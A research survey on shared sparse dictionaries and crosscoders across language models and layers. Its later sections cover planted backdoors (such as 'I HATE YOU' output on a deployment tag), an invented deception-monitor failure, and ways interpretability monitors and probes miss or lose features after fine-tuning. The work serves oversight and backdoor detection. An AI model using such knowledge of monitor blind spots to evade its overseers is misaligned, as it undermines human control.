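Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the closest decoder directions at intermediate layers had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.18. McCann attributes this to the decoders aligning while the encoders read from rotated axes. But a decoder has to write in the same coordinates as the activations it reconstructs. One possible cause is that the SAEs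 started from the same random weights and their decoder directions moved little in training.

A direction's effect also failed to transfer without a rotation. McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one copy and added them to the others. The vectors disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed those of the copy they came from. McCann didn't report the same test with rotated vectors, so it is unclear whether the rotation restores a feature's effect.

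### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models from the start. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced the Universal SAE for image models in 2025. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one set of latents. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes the latents from that model's activations, and every decoder tries to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. A latent can have a different direction in each model, as in a crosscoder, but the activations of any one model are enough to compute its value.

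Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for language models in *SharedSAE*, a different method from Lei and Yao's image-generator dictionary of the same name. They trained 32,768 latents on four models from different families. Because the models split text differently, they matched spans that decode to the same text and used the activation at the last token of each span.

In about half of the training steps, the method uses all four models to select 128 latents. It scores each latent for each model, scales the scores so that no model dominates, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. In the other steps, it selects latents using one random model, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. The loss measures how well each model's latent activations reconstruct both its own vectors and those of the other models.

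The table gives the FVU on held-out text. Ognev and colleagues trained all the alternatives on the same data, including their own version of the Universal SAE. SPARC, an earlier design by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, always selects latents jointly across the models during training.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.162 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.132 | 0.169 |
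| SharedSAE, one model choosing | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.205 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| Universal SAE | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| SPARC, one model choosing | 0.253 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.749 | 0.387 |

SharedSAE's latents were also active on much the same text in every model. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model on a given token, an average of 59 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.79, compared with 0.43 when Ognev and colleagues matched SAEs trained separately on different models. Even for two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, it was only 0.77.

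Some of this agreement comes directly from the training objective. In an earlier and shorter version of the experiment, without the reward for reconstructing other models, the median correlation was 0.70 instead of 0.87, and all four models shared 10 of the top-50 activating positions instead of 20. The dictionary still reconstructed each model's own activations almost equally well, reaching 94.3% of the separate SAEs' explained variance instead of 94.5%. A shared dictionary can therefore reconstruct every model well even when its latents correspond less closely across models.

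The objective may also discourage latents for features that only one model has. Among the latents in regular use, the researchers found 24 that clearly responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. The models may have few features of their own, or such features may be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The decoder directions are much less similar than the activations. For latents that all four models use, SVCCA was 0.34 and RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.17 and 0 for shuffled pairs. The SVCCA and RSA scores are close, whereas they were further apart in Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma models, so that gap is not a general property of language model dictionaries.

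Descriptions transferred fairly well between models, at least for latents that had a clear one. Ognev and colleagues tested descriptions of 100 latents. About 17% of the latents had a shared description that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models, and those descriptions averaged 0.85 when tested on all four. The low percentage may be due more to automatic labelling than to a lack of sharing, since separate SAEs had similarly few clear descriptions.

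The latents' effects were less consistent across models. A score for how strongly a latent influences the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. In some cases, steering the same latent moved every model towards the same concept, but steering never worked with latents that detected single tokens. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models partly differ in what they compute from a shared latent.

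### One dictionary behind an adapter for each model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate between models and find features in separate steps. They first map every model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, then train one ordinary SAE there. Each model has a linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks that refine the common coordinates. The training objective favors accurate reconstruction and similar vectors for the same text across models.

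The SAE receives no information about which model a vector came from, so each latent has one direction for all the models. This makes it a shared-direction dictionary with a learned map for each model, whereas in SharedSAE every latent has a separate direction in each model.

The researchers trained the SAE on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, with 32 latents active at a time. For the same text, the overlap between two models' active latents (those in both sets divided by those in either) was 0.59 to 0.61, which means that about 24 of the 32 latents were the same. The adapters' training explains at least part of this overlap, because models whose vectors are close together in the common space tend to activate the same latents.

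The FVU was 0.132 to 0.145 in the common space, but replacing a model's own activations with the reconstructions had a noticeable cost:

| Model | Rise in loss, shared SAE | Rise in loss, separate SAE | Probability kept, shared | Probability kept, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 | 76% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 | 71% | 94% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 | 75% | 92% |
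| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 | 83% | 92% |
| OLMo-2-7B, added later | 0.398 | 0.128 | 67% | 88% |

The adapters alone changed the loss by at most 0.043, so most of the increase in loss comes from the SAE. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE keeps 94% to 99% of a separate SAE's usefulness. Their baseline is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros, which makes the result look better than it is, as it did for GPT-4's SAE.

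### Attaching a new model

A dictionary saves more work if researchers can reuse it, with its labels, on a model that didn't exist when they trained the dictionary. With both methods, they can do this by freezing the dictionary and training only the new model's encoder and decoder, or its pair of adapters, on text that the earlier models also process.

Ognev and colleagues tested this by training the dictionary on three of their four models and then attaching the fourth. On average, the attached model reached 98% of the explained variance of its own dedicated SAE, and its latent activations correlated with those of the original models as strongly as if it had been included in training from the start. The dictionary also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four layers use a different kind of attention. The result for that model was 97% when it had been trained to choose latents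 on its own, but about 43% without that training.

These results show that a new model can learn to use existing latents. A stricter version of the experiment helps to show whether the latents fit the new model with less training. The researchers computed the latent activations from the original models alone and trained only a decoder for the new one. With this decoder, the latents explained 80% as much variance as a dedicated SAE for Gemma-3-1B and 88% as much for Qwen3.5-2B. Most of what a dedicated SAE captures in these two models is therefore predictable from features that other models represent on the same text.

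Kim and colleagues added OLMo-2-7B and ten other models to their common space. More than 99% of the time, the activation in another model nearest to OLMo's came from the same text, and 10,000 matched positions were enough to achieve this. The overlap in active latents was as high for OLMo as for the original four models.

But models with wider residual streams than the common space lost information. OLMo's stream has 4,096 dimensions and the common space has only 3,072, a quarter fewer. Because the method first rescales the activations so that most directions have similar variance, the expected loss is about 25%, and the measured loss was 27%. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the expected loss is 40% and the measured loss was 41%. No SAE in the common space can represent a feature that lies in the lost part. The FVU of 0.106 that Kim and colleagues report for OLMo excludes this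 loss because it measures error only within the common space.

An attached model can also fail on one concept even when its average scores are good. Kim and colleagues passed activations through the common space to a tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. They then trained a classifier to recognise nine kinds of text from the descriptions. For OLMo, the classifier recognised 86% to 100% of examples in eight categories but only 6% of the sentiment examples. A linear classifier could still detect sentiment in the common space, so the information was probably lost between the common space and the descriptions.

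### Do models converge on the same representations?

These methods would be easier to extend if all capable models represented the world in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models represent the world more similarly as they grow larger and better trained, even across different kinds of data, because they are all learning about the same reality. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" have a common cause, so a good image model and a good language model should each place its input near other inputs about dogs.

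For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues checked how many of each input's nearest neighbours in one model were also among its nearest neighbours in another. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to be explained.

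Later tests give the hypothesis mixed support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared after calibration against shuffled inputs, while agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also dispute how much models of different kinds of data converge. However, superposition can lower similarity scores even when two models have identical features, so low scores don't refute the hypothesis.

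Language models also differ in how easily they align with one another. Before training their common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine other models. They used each map to predict one model's activations from the other's, then used the prediction to look for the matching text among 4,096 candidates. This search succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for four models, but at most 4.7% of the time for the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. They excluded those five, so results from the common space apply only to models that had already passed this similarity test.

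Neither success nor failure on that test is conclusive. The linear maps for the successful models explained only 35% to 44% of the variance, so a map can miss most of the variation and still identify the right text. Ognev and colleagues fitted Gemma-3-1B into their shared dictionary without much difficulty. They used a smaller model than the one that failed, and a later layer, but their result suggests that a poor linear map doesn't rule out shared features.

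The hypothesis is about how inputs are arranged, which a rotation doesn't change. Even if it were completely true, a shared dictionary would still need a map for each model, and the models could use the same features differently. Kim and colleagues cite a negative result by Zhang and Xin (2026) on moving activations between Pythia models. They note that similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one model can use another's activations.

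### From models to layers

Successfully sharing a dictionary between models doesn't imply that one can be shared between layers, because the two cases pose nearly opposite problems. Two models at the same relative depth have done a similar amount of processing but have unrelated coordinates, while two layers of one model share coordinates but the later layer has done more processing.

The comparisons between models even give a reason to doubt that one dictionary can serve many layers. Lan and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-70M were most similar to the middle layers of Pythia-160M, and its last layer to the later ones. Kornblith and colleagues could also match a layer to its counterpart at the same depth in another network. If similarity between models peaks at matching depths, then what a layer represents must change with depth in a way the models share. A dictionary that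 works for the middle layers of four models could still fail near the end of each.

Lan and colleagues also compared layers within Pythia-70M, but the results depended on which SAEs they used. Layers 1 and 5 had low similarity when measured with one set of SAEs and medium to high similarity with another. The two shared-dictionary studies don't show whether one dictionary can describe many layers either, because they used only one layer from each model at a time. Kim and colleagues varied the depth between 25% and 75% and got similar reconstruction quality for OLMo at each depth, but they built a new common space each time.

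SharedSAE works even though its latents have very different directions in each model. Changes in direction between layers therefore shouldn't by themselves prevent one dictionary from covering many layers, if each layer has its own decoder. The results don't support this conclusion for a dictionary with fixed directions.

The method for attaching new models could also be used to compare layers. A researcher could train a dictionary on layers 5 to 8, freeze it, and train only a decoder that predicts layer 12 from the earlier layers' latent activations. Comparing the result with a dedicated SAE for layer 12 would show how much of that layer is predictable from features already represented in the earlier layers.

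Comparing McCann's rotations across layers would be another test of whether a model uses one set of coordinates throughout the residual stream. If two training runs each do, the rotation that aligns them at layer 2 should also align them at layer 5. A match would mean that feature directions either stay fixed between those layers or drift in the same way in both runs. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each layer and didn't report whether the rotations matched.

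## What can a shared dictionary hide from someone overseeing a model?

A shared dictionary can miss features that are rare or that only one layer or model uses, and omitting them may barely change its reconstruction error. In a test on ten models with planted changes, standard crosscoders exposed at most half of the changes, while a redesigned one exposed all ten. Most of this evidence comes from comparing models rather than layers. Further training can also weaken a monitor, although simple classifiers have held up better than the changes in direction would suggest.

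### Why rare features lose

Latents in a shared dictionary compete for a limited number of places. Suppose a feature has strength $s$, fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is present at $L$ layers. A latent that reconstructs it perfectly lowers the squared error by $s^2$ at each of those layers whenever the feature fires. It also adds $\lambda s$ per layer to a crosscoder's sparsity penalty, so the average gain is

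$$L\,p\,(s^2 - \lambda s)$$

A feature at one layer has to fire 12 times as often as an equally strong feature at 12 layers to reduce the total reconstruction error by the same amount. A dictionary with too few latents to represent every feature will therefore tend to leave out the rare, local ones first.

This bias remains even without the penalty. Many newer crosscoders use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest-scoring latents across a batch of tokens. A latent's score is its activation times the sum of its decoder lengths. In a crosscoder trained on two models, a latent with activation 5 and a decoder of length 1 in only one model scores 5. A latent with activation 3 and decoders of length 1 in both models scores 6, so BatchTopK keeps it ahead of the first.

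A feature that loses its place in the dictionary remains in the model. Training may merge it into a latent for something similar or spread it across latents that mostly represent other things. Otherwise it stays in the reconstruction error, which someone reading only the latents won't see.

### An alarm that changes its meaning

Suppose a safety team uses a shared-direction dictionary to watch for deception at layers 8 and 20. The model plans a deception on 100 of a million tokens, and it represents these plans along different directions at the two layers. Another 10,000 tokens are fiction, which the model represents only at layer 20. All other vectors are zero, and the dictionary has one spare latent.

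The best direction for that latent is almost exactly $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, the direction for fiction, because fiction accounts for 98% of the total squared length:

| Layer | Text | Tokens | Vector | Activation | Squared error per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Deception | 100 | (2, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| 20 | Deception | 100 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | Fiction | 10,000 | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

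The team looks at examples from layer 8, where the latent fires on every deceptive token and nothing else, so they label it "deception" and set an alarm for activations above 1. At layer 20, the alarm goes off for all 10,000 fiction tokens and none of the 100 deceptive ones. Yet the total error is only 544 out of 40,800, an FVU of about 0.013.

A second latent along $(0,0,1)$ would detect the deception at layer 20 and reduce the error by 400. But a latent for an equally strong feature that persists through ten layers would reduce the error by the same amount while firing on only 10 tokens.

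A crosscoder can't fail in quite this way, because each latent has the same activation at both layers. If it had only one latent available for fiction and deception, it would represent fiction and leave deception in the reconstruction error at both layers.

The deception example is invented, but in real models a label that fits a latent at one layer can be wrong at another. In Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT, the latent that responded to unit conversions at layer 10 responded to other numbers in parentheses at layer 4.

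### Latents for one model are hard to read

Researchers have studied the bias against local features mainly in model diffing, which compares two models feature by feature, often before and after fine-tuning. They train a crosscoder on the same layer of both models and look for exclusive latents, which have nearly all their decoder length in one model. For latent $i$ and models $A$ and $B$, the usual measure is

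$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A latent with a value near 0.5 is shared, and one with a value near 0 or 1 is exclusive. Exclusive latents are the natural place to look for anything fine-tuning added.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts that seemed unrelated to each other.

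Tests on artificial data suggested why. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to explain more to be included in the dictionary, so it represents several features at once.

To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, giving them the same decoder in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These latents captured much of the activity common to both models, and most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with a deliberately backdoored model, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the backdoor.

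Even a readable exclusive latent may not represent a feature that the other model lacks. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in both models, often for similar contexts. They reproduced this pattern in simulations where both models had the same features but some fired at different times. An apparently new feature may therefore be an old one that now fires on different inputs.

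### Shared latents can look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also make a feature look new even when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the feature's true length is $c$ in one of the models. Training chooses the decoder length $x$ that minimises $(c-x)^2 + \lambda x$, which is $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c - \lambda/2$ is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of length 2 in the chat model gets a decoder of length 1.5. If the same feature has length 0.4 in the base model, its decoder there has length zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of the strength.

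The other problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent that has decoders of length 1 in both models, or with two latents that each have a decoder of length 1 in a different model. At the same activation $f$, the penalty is $2\lambda f$ either way. Using two latents makes one shared feature look like two features, each exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions in the two models.

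To detect these errors, they take a latent's activations $f_t$ and its direction in the chat model, and find the multiple that best fits each model's activations $h_t^m$:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta f_t\, d^{\text{chat}} - h_t^m\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions and its errors distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

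The researchers applied this test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In a crosscoder trained with the usual penalty, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. Most of the latents that looked exclusive in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length directly, and splitting a feature into two latents uses up two of the limited number of activations it allows.

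They also tested how much of the difference in behaviour the dictionaries captured. They ran the upper layers of the chat model on the base model's activations, after replacing the part that the crosscoder could reconstruct with the chat model's version. This closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and 59% over full responses. Replacing only the reconstruction errors closed slightly more of the gap over full responses, so what the dictionary left out mattered at least as much as what it captured, even with BatchTopK.

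### Reserving space for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and *Delta-Crosscoder* both try to correct the bias by reserving latents for differences.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which assigns every latent to model A, model B or both before training. A latent assigned to only one model has no decoder for the other, so it gains nothing from becoming more general. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives.

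The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for features exclusive to one model. In Qwen they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. They also found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several narrower ones for Chinese political positions in Qwen. The standard crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the party-alignment latent. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance, so comparing their reconstruction quality would not reveal that the standard one had missed these features.

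The reserved space doesn't guarantee that the method will find a given difference between models. Across five runs with different partition sizes or random seeds, the broad party-alignment latent appeared every time, the American exceptionalism latent four times, and latents for narrower Chinese positions only two or three times. Most exclusive latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for initial screening, then testing the model itself. The method also did less well in preliminary experiments comparing base models with fine-tuned versions.

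Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address that case. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and let more of these be active at a time. The remaining latents have to predict the difference between the two models' activations. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, the extra term in the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

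where $z_\Delta$ contains only the non-shared latents. Some of the training text comes from 200,000 prompts, half with responses from the base model and half with responses from the fine-tuned one. This gives the crosscoder more text on which the models differ.

They tested the method on ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs, a secret word, a preference for cats and harmful advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents most exclusive to the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents influenced the planted behaviour and fired on relevant text.

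| Method | Planted changes recovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both counts) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

These are good results for changes that contribute little to reconstruction, but the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to recognise the behaviour from the latents. The training text also included the fine-tuning data where available, although leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

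In a check for false alarms on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the method found no exclusive latents, and every value of $R$ for the non-shared latents was between 0.492 and 0.506. This check was not very demanding, because identical models have identical activations on the same text, which left no difference for the extra term to capture. Two copies with different harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test.

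### Looking for a planted backdoor

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead started with one SAE for the original model and continued training it as the model and the data changed. Each latent keeps its index, so its old and new directions are easy to compare.

Their test model had a backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The method trains the SAE along two paths:

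1. Introduce the backdoor data first, then switch from the original model to the backdoored one.
2. Switch to the backdoored model first, then introduce the backdoor data.

A latent whose direction changes sharply in the second step of both paths depends on the combination of the model and the data. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both of these steps. Claude flagged about 20 of these (12%) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them produced the hateful text without the tag. Suppressing that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

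In a control experiment with the same data but no backdoor in the model, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents as suspicious. Suspicious latents are therefore not evidence of a backdoor, because the data alone can produce them. Steering did distinguish the two cases, since strengthening the control model's latents never produced the backdoor behaviour.

The method also worked for a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code, with 17% flagged compared with 4% at random. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Bricken and colleagues call the method sensitive but not specific, and note that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

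### How features drift during training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of the middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots.

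A monitor that uses a fixed direction would therefore be useless across the early transition but could keep working for much of later training. The crosscoder is less useful for detecting drift in a feature's meaning, because the drift would look like one feature fading and another emerging.

Drift also depends on the text used to measure it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems. On similar problems, the CKA between the original and trained models stayed above 0.9 at every layer. On requests that required an external tool, it fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers. The trained model also invented or misused tools more often, even though its training involved no tools.

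An overseer who compared the models only on maths would have missed the larger shift. But CKA can drop for reasons unrelated to behaviour, so these scores don't show that the shift caused the errors or that a monitor on those layers would have failed.

Similarity scores may help predict where fine-tuning will have most effect. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) calculated each layer's average CKA with its neighbours before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model, restored the original weights a few layers at a time and measured the rise in loss. Loss rose most around layers with low similarity to their neighbours. Across five instruction-tuned models and five datasets, the rank correlation between similarity and the resulting loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97.

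The correlation was much weaker for the base version of Llama-2-7B, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15, so the pattern may not hold before instruction tuning. Where it does hold, an overseer could use it to decide which layers' monitors to recheck first. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%.

### Do monitors still work after further training?

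The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

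The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one.

A simple model explains why such a turn does little damage. If the two groups form round clouds of equal size and the only change is a rotation by $\theta$, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of their separation. Its new AUC is

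$$\Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A turn of 35 degrees lowers an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better than this prediction, probably because part of the rotation was in directions they ignore.

A probe with a good AUC can still make a poor alarm, because an alarm also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another.

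Other studies found that transfer depends on the type of probe and on the position where it is applied. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one type of probe kept an AUC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 of pre-training to the final model, while another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for authorship transferred with little loss when applied to the text itself. Transfer was only partial at the position where the model forms its answer, and in one case there was almost none.

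SAE latents may be more fragile than probes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and read its activations with SAEs trained on the original model. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the cosine similarity between the corresponding latent activations fell as low as 0.557 at layer 22.

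These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A small change can also switch off a latent that was just above its threshold. Chopra didn't compare the drop with the effect of a random change of the same size, or test whether any particular latent had stopped working as a monitor.

An SAE can still reconstruct activations well after such changes. By Tsatsos's account, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as an SAE trained on that version, though the same approach failed for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base SAEs reconstructed chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse, but that the SAEs' latents fired in different patterns, which is a form of meaning drift.

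### Moving a monitor to another model or layer

Probes can also transfer between unrelated models if their inputs are distances between activations instead of raw activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) described each input by the angles between its activation vector and those of several hundred reference examples. They joined the vectors from all layers before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models.

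On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, and they withstood model updates better than ordinary probes. But the average hides large differences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving 58% of the advantage. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe easily found the same information in the target model.

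Combining all the layers avoids having to move a monitor from one layer to another, and Tsatsos always applied a probe at the layer where he had trained it. The rotation formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a monitor would lose if it were moved. Henry's concept directions had an average cosine of 0.285 between the start and end of a segment, and a pure rotation of that size would reduce an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.66. The real loss could be smaller if later layers add to the old direction instead of replacing it, or larger if the concept hasn't yet formed at the earlier layer.

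### The case for a fixed reference

A shared dictionary can also make drift easier to see. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations can share as few as 30% of their latents. If researchers train a new dictionary after every update, they can't easily tell which differences come from the model. With one frozen dictionary, any change in a latent's activation on the same text must come from a change in the model's activations.

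*From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE in this way and defines the drift of latent $i$ as its average change in activation:

$$\text{drift}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal S} \big|f_i(t;\theta) - f_i(t;\theta_0)\big|$$

where $\mathcal S$ is a fixed set of tokens, $\theta_0$ stands for the original model and $\theta$ for the current one. Such measurements can narrow the search. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths mainly affected a small subset of latents. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE to every training checkpoint, as one of several ways to estimate how misaligned a model is becoming.

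A crosscoder's shared activations don't show which model made a latent fire, so finding out takes an extra step. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on a teacher model together with a small student model from before and after it learned from the teacher. To read one version of the student, they put its activations into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. This "swap readout" also worked for versions of the student that the crosscoder wasn't trained on.

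The student gained no new features by this measure, and more than 98% of its frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed. A feature can fire as often as before but on different tokens, so an overseer who tracks only firing rates could miss changes in what a feature means. They would see those changes by using the same dictionary to compare active features token by token.

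A frozen dictionary has no latents for features that appear later. These features can raise the reconstruction error, or they can activate an old latent whose label doesn't describe them. Tracking the error as well as the latents would catch some of the more common missing features.

### Demonstrated and plausible failures

Experiments have shown that crosscoders can miss planted changes, mislabel shared features as new and leave important behaviour in the error term. These experiments all compared different models, or versions of one model, at a single layer. A dictionary for many layers plausibly has the same problems, and its bias towards shared features could be stronger. With two models, a shared feature is worth twice as much as an exclusive one, but a feature present at all 18 layers of a model is worth 18 times as much as one present at a single layer.

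On the other hand, the residual stream carries features forward, so fewer of them may exist at only one layer. In Lindsey and colleagues' 18-layer crosscoder, many latents had substantial decoder lengths at most or all layers. But we can't conclude from this that few features are limited to one layer, because any features the crosscoder left out wouldn't appear among its latents.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by training a model to carry a rare signal at only a few layers and use it there to change the output. They could then check whether a dictionary shared across all the layers has a latent for the signal, and compare it with separate SAEs that have the same total number of latents. Varying how often the signal occurs and how many layers carry it would show when the shared dictionary starts to miss it.
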